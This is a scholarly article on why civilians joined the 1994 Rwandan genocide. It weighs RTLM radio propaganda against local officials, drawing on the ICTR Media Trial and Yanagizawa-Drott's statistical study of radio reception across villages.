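# Local authorities and radio in mobilizing participation in the Rwandan genocide

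## Rwanda in 1994: the state, the war, the radio stations and the killing

Over about a hundred days between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Community courts later prosecuted some 510,000 people for violent crimes committed during the genocide. About 85 percent were charged as ordinary civilians. Killers and victims often came from the same village.

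Scholars disagree about why so many civilians took part. Some give a large role to radio, above all to Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners founded in 1993. Others, relying mostly on interviews with perpetrators, think that local officials and notables, fear of the war and face-to-face recruitment mattered most. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of the Rwandan state, which reached unusually far into rural life, and of the war it was fighting.

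### Hutu, Tutsi and the state before 1990

Hutu and Tutsi spoke one language, Kinyarwanda, shared a religion and lived side by side in most of the country. According to *History*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report on the genocide, "Tutsi" first described a person rich in cattle and later the ruling elite, while "Hutu" meant the follower of someone more powerful. Belgium, which ruled Rwanda after the First World War, hardened the distinction. Its administrators reserved official posts for Tutsi, and in the 1930s they registered every Rwandan as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa (a third group of about 1 percent) and recorded the group on identity cards. Some 15 percent declared themselves Tutsi. Later governments kept the cards, and in 1994 men at roadblocks used them to choose whom to kill.

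Hutu politicians gained power between 1959 and independence in 1962. Tutsi refugees then attacked from abroad several times, and Hutu officials responded with reprisals against Tutsi inside the country, whom they accused of helping the invaders. By 1967 about 20,000 Tutsi were dead and more than 300,000 had fled. In December 1963 government ministers returned to their home districts to organize killings, which set a precedent for using the state's own network this way in 1994.

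General Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu from the north, took power in a coup in 1973. Two years later he made his party, the National Revolutionary Movement for Development (MRND), the only legal one. Every Rwandan belonged to it automatically, and the official in charge of each administrative level also headed the party there.

### The administrative ladder

| Level | Number or size | Head | How the head took office |
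|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | Ten, later eleven | Prefect | The national government filled the post |
| Commune | 145 in 1991, most with 40,000 to 50,000 people | Bourgmestre | The president named and removed them |
| Sector | About 5,000 people | Councilor | Election |
| Cell | About 1,000 people | *Responsable*, leading a committee of five | Election |

Below the cell, a neighbourhood leader called the *nyumbakumi* looked after ten households. Economists who have studied the genocide call the sector a "village".

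The bourgmestre was the official who mattered most to a farmer, while the prefect passed on orders and supervised. The bourgmestre allocated communal land, settled family and property disputes, found places in secondary schools and commanded the communal police. A 1974 decree allowed him to jail a resident for up to a week and impose small fines. His commune regularly reported births, deaths and movements in and out to higher authorities, and he told the secret service about suspicious persons. According to Human Rights Watch, the elected councilors who were supposed to advise him more often carried out his decisions, and cell committees spent more time executing orders than representing residents. The *nyumbakumi* supervised umuganda, the compulsory community work, and could fine those who stayed away. After war broke out in 1990, he also enforced night patrols and turns at roadblocks.

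This hierarchy had weakened by 1994. After other parties became legal in 1991, their activists drove several bourgmestres out of office. By the middle of 1992 people in many communes were refusing to pay taxes, and some also refused umuganda. In February 1993 the MRND agreed to replace the bourgmestres of about a third of the communes, many of which had become contested between parties. Rwandans' habit of obedience, which many accounts of the genocide take for granted, was therefore weakening in much of the country a year before the killing began.

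### The war and the Arusha agreement

By the late 1980s some 600,000 Rwandans lived in exile. Refugees in Uganda, many of them veterans of the Ugandan army, led the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), whose troops crossed into northern Rwanda on 1 October 1990. The RPF demanded the refugees' return and Habyarimana's removal. The Rwandan army, with French, Belgian and Zairian help, drove its troops back towards the border, and a guerrilla war followed.

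Habyarimana's government used the invasion against Tutsi at home. On the night of 4 October it staged a false rebel attack on the capital, Kigali, and then imprisoned some 13,000 people. The minister of justice called the Tutsi *ibyitso*, accomplices of the invaders. Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice* argues that the president and his advisers knew the danger was limited and exaggerated it to win support. Ordinary Hutu still had reason to be afraid. Many remembered the massacres of Hutu in neighbouring Burundi, and an RPF offensive in 1992 drove some 350,000 civilians from their homes.

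Foreign donors and street demonstrations pushed Habyarimana into a coalition with opposition parties in April 1992. According to the *U.S. Department of State Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1993* (1994), the five-party government ran daily business, but the president retained most executive, legislative and judicial authority. The parties' youth wings fought one another, and from 1992 regular soldiers trained the MRND's youth wing, the Interahamwe, as a militia. The Coalition for the Defense of the Republic (CDR), an openly anti-Tutsi party, had its own militia.

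The coalition negotiated with the RPF at Arusha, in Tanzania. Habyarimana dismissed the first accords of 1992 as "a scrap of paper", but in August 1993 he signed a peace agreement that provided for a transitional government. The United Nations sent a small peacekeeping force to help install it. The transition was delayed, partly by violence. Hardliners in several parties, who became known collectively as Hutu Power, refused to govern with the RPF.

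### Radio Rwanda and RTLM

Until 1992 the state-owned Radio Rwanda was the president's mouthpiece. It broadcast his speeches before the news. It also announced appointments, dismissals and school examination results, which gave people practical reasons to listen. In March 1992 it aired a false warning that Tutsi were about to murder Hutu leaders in Bugesera, a region south of Kigali, and Hutu there massacred Tutsi. After the opposition parties entered government, they had Ferdinand Nahimana removed from the agency that ran the station. A new director, Jean-Marie Vianney Higiro, steered it towards neutrality.

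Hardliners responded by founding RTLM. The ICTR, the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda, later convicted Nahimana and another founder; its judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003), dates their planning committee to 1992. The station began broadcasting on 8 July 1993 according to Article 19's *Broadcasting Genocide*, or in August according to Human Rights Watch. RTLM was nominally private, but forty of its fifty original founders came from three northern prefectures, most of them from Habyarimana's home region, and they included two ministers, leading figures of the MRND and the CDR, and the vice-president of the Interahamwe. The businessman Félicien Kabuga, one of its chief financiers, had a daughter married to a son of the president. The station borrowed ministry equipment and broadcast on Radio Rwanda's frequencies during the morning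 hours when the state station was off the air, which encouraged listeners to connect the two.

The stations had little in common in tone. Higiro compared RTLM's programmes to talk among friends over beer in a bar, with no moderator and no concern for truth. The station played popular music and took calls from listeners, and its announcers repeated the callers' gossip without checking it. Some Tutsi even enjoyed the wit of the announcer Kantano Habimana, though he mocked them. RTLM also repeated the themes of the extremist press, chiefly the claim that Tutsi were natural allies of the RPF and meant to rule over the Hutu again.

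The size of RTLM's audience is uncertain. About 29 percent of households owned a radio in 1991, according to Human Rights Watch, while Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* cites United Nations figures that put ownership at under 10 percent of the population. The two figures are compatible, since one set served a household and often its neighbours or a whole bar. RTLM's signal did not cover the entire country, and nobody recorded who listened. Rwandans could also hear the RPF's Radio Muhabura in some areas, as well as the BBC and Voice of America.

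Accounts differ over what Radio Rwanda did once the genocide began. Human Rights Watch describes a takeover in which Higiro fled, a journalist dismissed in 1992 over the Bugesera massacre replaced him, and Radio Rwanda and RTLM then delivered a single message about destroying the "enemy". *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) describes a station that internal struggles left largely inactive in the first weeks and that was never as extreme as RTLM. The difference matters to the dispute about radio because, if Radio Rwanda carried much the same message as RTLM, people beyond RTLM's range heard it too, and a comparison of places with and without RTLM would miss part of broadcasting's effect.

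### The hundred days

On 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity remains in dispute shot down the president's plane. Within hours the Presidential Guard was killing moderate politicians, journalists and civil rights activists in Kigali. The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian soldiers guarding her were among the first to die. Extremists from the Hutu-dominated parties took over the key posts and formed an interim government. It declared a national curfew, and its soldiers and militiamen put up roadblocks and killed anyone they took to be Tutsi. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2015) puts the number of soldiers and militiamen at 45,000 to 50,000.

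The rest of the state joined in stages, starting with officials loyal to the MRND and the CDR. After the leaders announced on 12 April that the Tutsi were the only enemy, many officials of rival parties joined too. Some prefects and bourgmestres kept resisting until the interim government extended the killing to their areas.

Human Rights Watch's *The Organization* uses surviving letters and minutes to show how orders moved down the administrative hierarchy in these weeks. The ministry of the interior told prefects to hold meetings about "security", prefects passed the order to bourgmestres, and bourgmestres alerted councilors and cell heads. On 19 April the bourgmestre of Bwakira, a commune in the west, told his subordinates to call residents out with whistles and drums so that nobody would be absent. Bourgmestres sent councilors or their assistants from house to house to sign up all adult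 men for patrols and roadblocks, or posted rosters in the usual places for public notices.

During the genocide, the routine powers of bourgmestres could determine whether people lived or died. The communes kept the population registers, so bourgmestres ruled on who counted as Tutsi. When neighbours threatened the children of a woman in Bwakira, the bourgmestre there searched the files back to 1948, found that their great-grandfather was Hutu and wrote that no one must harm them. Bourgmestres also issued the permits people needed to travel. They could reward participants with land and send police or militiamen to burn the house of a man who refused to take part.

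Letters of this kind, from a limited number of communes, show what an official could do with his office but not how many men he mobilized that way. Formal rank did not always determine who gave the orders. Human Rights Watch found that some sub-prefects overshadowed prefects and some lieutenants ignored colonels, and party leaders sometimes took over where administrators showed no zeal. The "local authorities" in the debate about participation therefore include party leaders and notables whom people obeyed, as well as office-holders.

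The RPF had meanwhile resumed the war. Its victory in July ended the genocide.

### Counting the killers and the dead

The new government held more than 120,000 suspects, and its courts could try only a few thousand a year. *The contribution of the Gacaca jurisdictions to resolving cases* (2025), the closing report of Penal Reform International's monitors, who finished their fieldwork in 2009, describes the gacaca courts set up to deal with the backlog. A law of January 2001 created these courts for genocide cases by adapting gacaca, a traditional way of settling disputes between neighbours. That October Rwandans elected more than 254,000 lay judges. All adult residents of a cell sat in its general assembly, where neighbours gave evidence against one another. Defendants who confessed could serve half of their sentence as community service.

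The courts sorted suspects by the gravity of the charge. Category 1 covered planners, organizers, instigators and supervisors, together with leaders in parties, the army, religious bodies and militias. Category 2 covered other people accused of killings or serious attacks, or of helping in them. Category 3 covered property offences. Using national gacaca records, Yanagizawa-Drott counts about 77,000 people prosecuted in Category 1 and 433,000 in Category 2. He calls the first group "militia violence" and the second "individual violence", but these labels are rough. Category 1 also includes officials, such as a bourgmestre accused of organizing a massacre, so the totals do not distinguish violence by officials from violence by militias. Groups also commonly carried out the violence he labels "individual".

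Prosecution is also an imperfect measure of participation. PRI's researchers often found that residents kept silent together because they feared reprisals, and political authorities sometimes interfered in trials. Verpoorten (2012), in *The Intensity of the Rwandan Genocide*, found that the figures for 1,484 sectors were highly skewed, with many outliers. She also had to correct for survival bias, because a measure that relies on survivors is too low where few people survived. Totals also depend on the counting method. Nyseth Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo (2014), in *Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts*, estimated that more than one million people participated. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, revised this to between 847,233 and 888,307. Both estimates exceed the 510,000 in the two violent categories, probably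 in part because they include people accused only of looting.

Estimates of the dead vary about as widely. Human Rights Watch's *Justice Compromised* (2011) gives more than half a million, including over three-quarters of the country's Tutsi. Rogall uses the common figure of 800,000, and an official Rwandan count based on a July 2000 census gives 1,074,017.

### Onset, spread and participation

Arguments about radio and local authorities often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is what started the genocide, which concerns the decisions a small number of people in Kigali made before and just after 6 April. Human Rights Watch's *Rwanda* (2006), drawing on documents from the months before, argues that the organizers had prepared a "civilian self-defense system" for the genocide and that the violence was not a spontaneous eruption of hatred.

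Another question is what spread the killing from the capital to the rest of the country. Straus points out that it began at once in some regions and took two weeks or longer to start in others, so an explanation has to account for the delay as well as the violence. The relevant evidence is dates, troop movements and the conduct of particular prefects and bourgmestres.

The third question is why an ordinary man joined once the killing had reached his hill. He may have believed a broadcast, obeyed a councilor, followed his brothers, feared the RPF, wanted a neighbour's cattle, or some combination of these. Interviews are the most direct evidence, though they depend on the memory and honesty of men with reason to excuse themselves. Counts of prosecutions by village reflect both spread and participation, which are hard to separate in such data. For example, if RTLM persuaded one councilor, who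 then fetched forty men who had never heard the station, radio would help to explain why the killing reached that sector, but the men would have joined because of the councilor's visit.

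## The Media Trial and the claim that radio drove the genocide

Popular accounts often give RTLM a leading part in the genocide. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers, wrote in his memoir that radio in Rwanda "was akin to the voice of God" and that many people would respond if it called for violence. The journalist Linda Melvern called the station "a propaganda weapon unlike any other". Samantha Power, writing in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 2001, described killers with "a machete in one hand and a radio transistor in the other". Straus, who collects these statements to dispute them, considers them the majority view. Some Rwandans shared it. François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, the prosecutor of Kigali in 1994, later testified that people had called the station "Radio Machete".

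Straus finds two causal mechanisms in this literature. The first is that broadcasts planted hatred and fear of the Tutsi, which later made listeners willing to kill. The second is that Rwandans regarded the radio as an authority and obeyed when it ordered them to kill. Hatred would have built up over months and affected mainly regular listeners, whereas an order can work within the hour, but only on someone who hears it and believes that those in power back it. Alison Des Forges, a historian who worked for Human Rights Watch, relayed a report that one bourgmestre told people to treat what they heard on the radio as coming from him. If the report is accurate, people in his commune had an official's instruction to obey RTLM, and either side of the dispute could cite the case as support.

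Straus objects that few authors had tested the strong claim. Most reasoned from the content of broadcasts, without establishing who heard them or how listeners interpreted them. They also assumed that audiences do what a message urges, a model that decades of research on political communication have largely discredited. Other scholars he cites took a middle position. Darryl Li, who interviewed perpetrators, thought that RTLM made killing seem routine and legitimate but doubted that it could cause violence instantly. Alan Kuperman pointed out that the army had its own communications and did not need a public station to coordinate.

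### The case against three media leaders

The most detailed evidence for the strong claim that radio drove the genocide comes from the Media Trial at the ICTR. The accused were Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian and co-founder of RTLM; Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a foreign ministry lawyer and a founder of both RTLM and the CDR; and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. Prosecutors charged all three with genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, complicity in genocide, direct and public incitement to commit genocide, and crimes against humanity. In 2002 the judges acquitted Nahimana and Barayagwiza of murder as a crime against humanity because the prosecution conceded it had no evidence for that count.

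The ICTR trial chamber had several hundred tapes of RTLM and concentrated on the broadcasts that the two sides considered most incriminating or most exculpatory. Many recordings were missing, so the judges also relied on regular listeners. A civil servant who had monitored RTLM for the ministry of information said that the station had spread petrol through the country little by little, so that one day it could set the whole country alight. Nsanzuwera had crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April and found the guards at every one listening to RTLM. A man who had guarded a roadblock in Cyangugu, in the south-west, said that he and his companions learned their leaders' instructions from the station.

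Much of the argument concerned the words *Inkotanyi* and *Inyenzi*. *Inkotanyi* meant the fighters of the RPF. *Inyenzi*, or cockroaches, had been a name for the Tutsi refugees who attacked Rwanda in the 1960s, and RTLM applied it to the RPF. The defence maintained that the station had warned the public about an armed enemy. The judges accepted part of this. They considered fear of the RPF a valid subject for public discussion and saw nothing improper in a December 1993 broadcast in which Barayagwiza recalled how Tutsi had treated his Hutu family. Several times, they also rejected the historian and expert witness Jean-Pierre Chrétien's reading of "Inkotanyi" as all Tutsi because the transcript did not support it.

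Other broadcasts were explicit. On 4 June 1994 the RTLM announcer Kantano Habimana called for the extermination of the Inkotanyi, said they belonged to one ethnic group and told listeners how to recognize them: "Just look at his small nose and then break it." When RTLM asked people to stop killing, it was usually out of concern for foreign opinion. On 18 May Habimana reported that France had promised help and said that no corpses should be visible by the roadside if such good news was to continue.

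Nahimana testified that extremists had taken over the station after 6 April, and he condemned its later broadcasts. The judges noted that the same journalists had been on air before and after that date. In their view, RTLM had begun by discussing ethnicity and gradually moved to an almost continuous call for extermination. In December 2003 they convicted all three men of genocide, conspiracy, incitement, extermination and persecution. They wrote that if the president's death was the trigger, then RTLM, *Kangura* and the CDR were "the bullets in the gun". Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences. Barayagwiza received 35 years because the authorities had violated his rights early in his detention, according to Crimes of War (2003). Crimes of War (2003) predicted that the verdict would be a decisive precedent for holding media organizations to account.

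### Broadcasts that named targets

The trial's most direct evidence that broadcasts affected the violence comes from cases in which the radio identified a person or place shortly before an attack. On 7 or 8 April, RTLM read out a car's licence number and warned guards at roadblocks in Nyamirambo, a district of Kigali, that the car was carrying Inkotanyi. The passengers were Désiré Nshunguyinka, a friend of the dead president, and three of his relatives. The guards killed all four almost as soon as the car arrived. In Gisenyi, in the north-west, a businessman heard the station name his brother on 7 April. Attackers killed the brother, his wife and seven children soon afterwards.

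One witness saw several hundred Tutsi take refuge in the Islamic Cultural Centre in Kigali. On 12 April the RTLM announcer Noël Hitimana came to the compound and asked some young Hutu why they were bringing food to *inyenzi*. About an hour later Habimana said on air that armed *inyenzi* were inside and that the army should know. According to the witness, nobody there had a weapon. Soldiers and Interahamwe surrounded the centre the next morning and killed almost everyone.

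RTLM also drew people out of hiding. On 11 April it told Tutsi who had fled their homes to return for a weapons search, and threatened to destroy the houses of those who stayed away. Most of those who returned died, including two neighbours of one witness. In May it invited "patriotic" Tutsi to join the Hutu at the roadblocks, then told its audience to look for the enemy there. Charles Kalinjabo, a professor who left his hiding place after the appeal, died at a roadblock. On 20 May the announcer Valérie Bemeriki accused several priests of storing and distributing weapons. Three of those she named were later killed, one in Butare eleven days after the broadcast.

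The trial judges did not always conclude that a broadcast had caused the killing that followed it. RTLM had threatened both Prime Minister Uwilingiyimana and the minister of information, who had tried to restrain the station, and both were killed on 7 April. The judges found no clear causal link in either case, because the two politicians were targets for many other reasons. They thought radio mattered more in the deaths of obscure people, whose names and whereabouts the public would not otherwise have known.

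Straus counts about ten instances in the judgment in which an attack followed the broadcast of a name or place, mostly in and around Kigali. He argues that even if the true number were twenty times as high, 200 incidents would be a small fraction of the attacks in the genocide. He concludes that RTLM did provoke violence directly, but on a limited scale and mainly near Kigali.

The count is good evidence against generalizing from these episodes to the whole country, but it is a poor measure of radio's total effect. Incidents differ greatly in size, and the one at the Islamic Cultural Centre killed hundreds of people. The tribunal was trying three men, so it had no reason to search Rwanda for every similar case. Most importantly, if months of propaganda made a farmer more willing to follow his councilor, the count would miss this, because no broadcast naming a victim would connect the station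 to what he did.

These episodes also show how victims were chosen more than how killers were recruited. The men who stopped Nshunguyinka's car were already guarding a roadblock in a city where militias were killing Tutsi when RTLM told them which car to stop, so the broadcast was not what brought them there.

### What the appeal upheld and reversed

The ICTR appeals chamber reexamined the causal claims in November 2007, in *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007). To prove that a broadcast instigated genocide, the prosecution had to show that the broadcast had contributed substantially to a killing, but not that the victim would otherwise have lived.

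From the broadcasts before 6 April, the appeals judges identified four cases in which Tutsi had reportedly died after RTLM named them. Two of these cases failed because the deaths were not adequately proved. In March 1994 the station had read out a letter from an RPF member that included the names of his children, but the evidence that the children were dead came only through Chrétien, an expert witness whose role was not to testify to disputed facts. In the other case, RTLM had accused the medical director of Cyangugu of chairing a rebel meeting, and a mob reportedly burned him alive days later. The evidence for the killing was a short account by a German doctor who never testified.

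The remaining victims were Charles Shamukiga, a Tutsi businessman whom Presidential Guard soldiers killed on 7 April, and Daniel Kabaka, whom gendarmes shot some days later. RTLM had been mentioning Shamukiga for months and Kabaka since March. The judges called the link between these broadcasts and the killings "tenuous". They reasoned that a longer interval between a broadcast and a death made it more likely that something else had caused the death, and that nobody had shown that the killers had heard RTLM. They therefore reversed the finding that broadcasts before 6 April had contributed substantially to genocide.

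The appeals judges upheld the finding that RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April had contributed to killings, citing among other cases the car in Nyamirambo, the brother in Gisenyi, the three priests and the people RTLM had lured home. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Nahimana did not appear to dispute the finding, Barayagwiza denied it without giving an argument, and the judges asked only whether a reasonable court could have reached it.

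The case against the newspaper *Kangura* was weaker. The tribunal could convict only for crimes committed in 1994, and *Kangura*'s best-known attacks on the Tutsi dated from 1990. The judges thought the newspaper was probably linked to the genocide because it had encouraged a climate of violence, but they did not find it proved beyond reasonable doubt that its early 1994 issues had contributed substantially to the killing.

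The final verdicts were much narrower than those of 2003. The court reversed the conspiracy convictions of all three men and Nahimana's conviction for genocide. Nahimana remained guilty of incitement and persecution because, as a superior, he had failed to prevent or punish the broadcasts after 6 April. The court also reversed Barayagwiza's convictions over RTLM, since the evidence did not show that he still controlled it after that date. His remaining genocide conviction concerned the CDR and its militia, and Ngeze's concerned the help he gave killers in Gisenyi, where he had supervised roadblocks and picked out Tutsi. The broadcasts therefore supported convictions for incitement and persecution, but not for genocide. The court reduced the sentences to 30 years for Nahimana and 32 for Barayagwiza, as *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007) reported, and to 35 for Ngeze.

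Félicien Kabuga, accused of financing RTLM, was a fugitive until French police arrested him near Paris in May 2020. The ICTR's successor court opened his trial in The Hague in September 2022, on charges that included genocide and incitement. In June 2023 the judges found him unfit to stand trial because of dementia. They proposed to continue with a procedure that could not end in a conviction, but the appeals judges rejected this, and in September 2023 the court suspended the case indefinitely without reaching a verdict on his role in RTLM.

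### Why guilt does not measure influence

A conviction for direct and public incitement is almost no evidence of how many people radio led to participate. The crime is complete once someone directly and publicly calls for genocide, intending that it happen, so a court can convict a broadcaster whom nobody obeyed. Instigation requires an effect, but a substantial contribution to a single killing can be enough.

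A further difficulty is that lawyers in the Media Trial selected the broadcasts that best served their side. This is proper in a trial, but it means the selection is not a representative sample of what RTLM transmitted. Witnesses described victims whom the station had named, but nobody had reason to count the people who heard RTLM and stayed at home, or the killers in places it did not reach.

It would also be a mistake to read the appeal judgment as evidence that nine months of propaganda before 6 April had no effect on listeners. The judges reversed the finding on those broadcasts because the prosecution had not proved a link between them and particular deaths. Propaganda could have made thousands of listeners slightly more likely to take part, and so added many participants, even if its effect on any one of them might never be provable. Estimating such an effect requires comparing people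 or places that RTLM reached with similar ones that it did not.

### The decision not to jam RTLM

The size of the radio's effect mattered for policy in 1994, when Dallaire and human rights advocates urged foreign governments to silence the station. The United States had an aircraft, Commando Solo, that could jam broadcasts. In a memorandum of 5 May, Frank Wisner, the under secretary of defense for policy, advised the White House against using it. He called jamming ineffective and expensive, citing Rwanda's mountains, international legal conventions and the danger to a poorly protected plane, and put the cost at about $8,500 per flight hour. By one estimate, jamming would have cost about $4 million in total, which at Wisner's rate would have paid for some 470 hours, or roughly twenty days of continuous flying.

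Most of the killing of Tutsi civilians was over by the middle of May, as Straus points out, so a jamming plane sent after Wisner's memorandum would have arrived late. This weakens the argument, based on the strong view of radio, that jamming was a very cheap way to save a great many lives and that the refusal is hard to defend. Jamming from 7 April could have kept the licence number of Nshunguyinka's car off the air, and perhaps the report about the Islamic Cultural Centre, but it would not have stopped a councilor from going house to house. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right that RTLM caused about a tenth of participation, silencing the station from the first day would still have left about nine-tenths of it.

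## The radio-reception study: an estimate that RTLM caused a tenth of participation

The economist Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM drew about 51,000 people into the genocide, or 9.9 percent of those later prosecuted for violence. He based the estimate on a statistical comparison of more than a thousand Rwandan villages, which he published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014 after circulating drafts from 2009. When he began, nobody had measured how many people the station had drawn in. He also inferred that much of its effect on militias came through listeners who recruited others in person, so his results do not support only the radio side of the dispute.

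### How a broadcast could recruit listeners and their neighbours

Radio could have persuaded the people who heard it. The government and the army backed RTLM, so a man who heard it call for killing could reasonably conclude that nobody would punish him for attacking Tutsi or taking their property. He could also conclude that refusing was dangerous, because the station treated Hutu who held back as accomplices of the enemy, and soldiers and militiamen killed thousands of Hutu opponents. He might join in without hating anyone, because the broadcasts had changed what he expected to gain or lose. Yanagizawa-Drott also allows that the broadcasts could have persuaded through emotion, with constant talk of Tutsi as cockroaches making some listeners want to take part.

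The effect could then reach people who had never heard the station. A man might join because a larger crowd made an attack safer, because he wanted to do as his neighbours did, or because he saw others loot without punishment. Someone with a radio might also have told him what the announcers were saying. Social influence could also reduce participation, because a man might leave the killing to his neighbours if enough of them were already doing it.

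Yanagizawa-Drott's 2009 draft contains a formal model of these choices. Each Hutu man in a village has some private information about how much he would gain from an attack, but he is unsure of the amount. Men with radios also hear a broadcast suggesting that the gain is high. A listener revises his own estimate and, knowing that every other listener has heard the same broadcast, expects more of them to join. If men are more willing to join when others do, which economists call strategic complementarity, this expectation adds to the broadcast's effect, and participation can jump once enough of the village is listening. If men are less willing to join when others do, the expectation weakens the effect.

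The draft, like a 2012 working paper by Yanagizawa-Drott, therefore described RTLM as a "coordination device". In the published article, he moved the model to an appendix and gave more attention to the spread of violence between villages.

### Mapping the signal and counting prosecutions

RTLM had two transmitters, one of 1,000 watts on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one of 100 watts in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott obtained their technical details from the state broadcasting agency. He entered these details and a digital map of the terrain into software that engineers use to predict signal strength. The software divided the country into cells 90 metres square and estimated whether an ordinary receiver in each cell could pick up the station. He used these estimates to calculate the share of each village's area that had reception.

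The average village had RTLM reception on 18.5 percent of its land. For Radio Rwanda, which had eight FM transmitters, the average was 86 percent. The measure shows where people could have heard RTLM but not whether they did, and critics have since questioned how well reception stands in for listening. In the 1991 census, average radio ownership in the communes studied was 34 percent.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people the gacaca courts prosecuted in each village. The average was 389, of whom 59 were in Category 1, which he called "militia violence", and 330 in Category 2, which he called "individual violence".

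His sample contains 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. He lost most of the others when matching the court records to the census, because the two sources often spelled a village's name differently or a commune had two villages with the same name. He also dropped some villages near the northern and north-eastern borders where the software gave wrong predictions. Those villages accounted for only 1.9 percent of prosecutions, and including them does not change the main results.

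### Hills as a source of chance differences

Simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading because RTLM's founders chose where to put the transmitters. One was on Mount Muhe, in the political heartland of Hutu Power, where few Tutsi lived. The RPF was also advancing from the north, and violence was heavier in the south, where reception was poorer. A simple comparison could therefore make radio appear to have reduced participation even if it increased participation everywhere people heard it.

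Yanagizawa-Drott therefore looked for differences in reception that nobody had chosen. Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills block them. Two villages in the same commune may be at the same altitude and the same distance from the transmitter on Mount Muhe, but a ridge may block the signal to only one of them. If the ridge's position is otherwise unrelated to violence, the village behind it shows roughly what would have happened in the other village without RTLM.

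He isolated these differences with the following regression, in which each village is one observation:

log(h) = βr + X′π + γ + ε

Here h is the number of people prosecuted, with one added because 20 villages had no prosecutions and zero has no logarithm. The variable r is the share of the village with RTLM reception, from 0 to 1, and β is the effect of that reception. X is a list of control variables and π their coefficients. The commune fixed effect, γ, is a separate constant for each of the 128 communes in the sample, and ε covers everything else that made one village more violent than another.

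The controls remove other differences between villages that might explain both their reception and their violence.

| Control | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest transmitter, and its square | The founders' choice of sites, and anything else that changes with distance from them |
| Average altitude, and its square | Differences between high villages, which receive signals better, and low ones |
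| Variance of altitude within the village, and its square | Differences between rugged and flat villages |
| Latitude and longitude | Gradual changes across the country, such as heavier violence towards the south |
| Commune fixed effects | Everything that villages in one commune had in common |
| Population and population density | The larger number of potential participants in larger villages, and differences in crowding |
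| Distance to the nearest major town, main road and border | Remoteness, and ease of access for soldiers, militias and refugees |
| Direction in which the village slopes | Differences between hillsides that face different ways |

Yanagizawa-Drott ran the regression with and without the variables in the last three rows. The estimate hardly changes, as it should if the hills distribute reception by chance.

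The regression includes commune fixed effects, so it compares villages only with others in the same commune, which had the same bourgmestre. Differences between zealous and reluctant bourgmestres therefore do not bias the estimate of radio's effect, but the study cannot measure how much these officials contributed to participation. The estimate could also miss part of radio's effect. If RTLM won over a bourgmestre who then mobilized every village in his commune equally, prosecutions would have risen as much in villages without reception as in villages with it, and the regression would have attributed none of the increase to radio.

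The fixed effects also remove the differences between communes, which account for 72 percent of the variation in reception, so the estimate comes from the remaining differences within communes.

Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether RTLM reception within communes was as good as random by checking whether it was correlated with other village characteristics. He found no significant relationship with population, density, slope, distance to towns, roads or the border, or reception of Radio Rwanda. He could not run the same check on ethnicity, schooling or wealth because he had those figures only by commune. The missing ethnicity data matter most, because the number of Tutsi in a village limited how many people could be attacked there. If villages with better reception also had more Tutsi, the estimated effect of radio would include differences in participation that were due to the size of the Tutsi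 population. The random placement of hills makes this unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out.

### Prosecutions rose with reception

Villages with better reception had more prosecutions in both categories. The outcome is a logarithm, so a coefficient of 0.484 means that going from no reception to full reception multiplies prosecutions by e to the power 0.484, or 1.62, an increase of 62 percent. Few villages in the data differ that much in reception. A more realistic difference is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, which for reception is 22.5 percentage points.

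| Type of violence | Coefficient, depending on controls | Full reception compared with none | One standard deviation more reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.484 to 0.526 | 62 to 69 percent more | 12 to 13 percent more |
| Militia | 0.544 to 0.582 | 72 to 79 percent more | 13 to 14 percent more |
| Individual | 0.418 to 0.465 | 52 to 59 percent more | 10 to 11 percent more |

The estimates are imprecise. With all the controls included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of full reception on total violence runs from an increase of about 2 percent to an increase of about 157 percent. The effect was therefore probably positive, but it could have been small or very large. The direction of the effect on individual violence is less certain, because that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level and its 95 percent interval includes zero. The apparent difference between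 militia and individual violence could also be due to chance.

Yanagizawa-Drott divided villages by level of reception and found that militia violence hardly changed while reception was low, then rose sharply past a certain level. That pattern fits the idea that men joined militias more readily when they knew that many people around them had heard the same broadcasts. Individual violence did not show this pattern. The confidence intervals are wide here too, and Yanagizawa-Drott accepts that other explanations would fit the results for militia violence.

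The effect remained when he repeated the main analysis leaving out one district at a time, and when he left out the most violent 1 percent of villages. It was more sensitive to extreme villages when he used the number of prosecutions instead of its logarithm. This is a reason to prefer the logarithm, but also a sign of how unevenly the violence was distributed.

### Radio Rwanda and the household survey

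RTLM reception might matter only because places that received it well also tended to have good radio reception in general. Radio Rwanda might also have affected the number of prosecutions, because after the genocide it became the new government's main broadcaster and might have encouraged survivors and witnesses to come forward. Places with good reception could then have had more prosecutions because witnesses were more willing to speak, even if no more people had taken part in the killing.

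Yanagizawa-Drott therefore ran a placebo test, estimating the effect of Radio Rwanda's reception in the same way. He assumed that Radio Rwanda should have had little or no effect on violence because its content was much less extreme. He found no significant effect on any type of prosecution. When he included both stations together, the coefficient for RTLM rose slightly, to 0.560 for total violence, and the one for Radio Rwanda was almost exactly zero.

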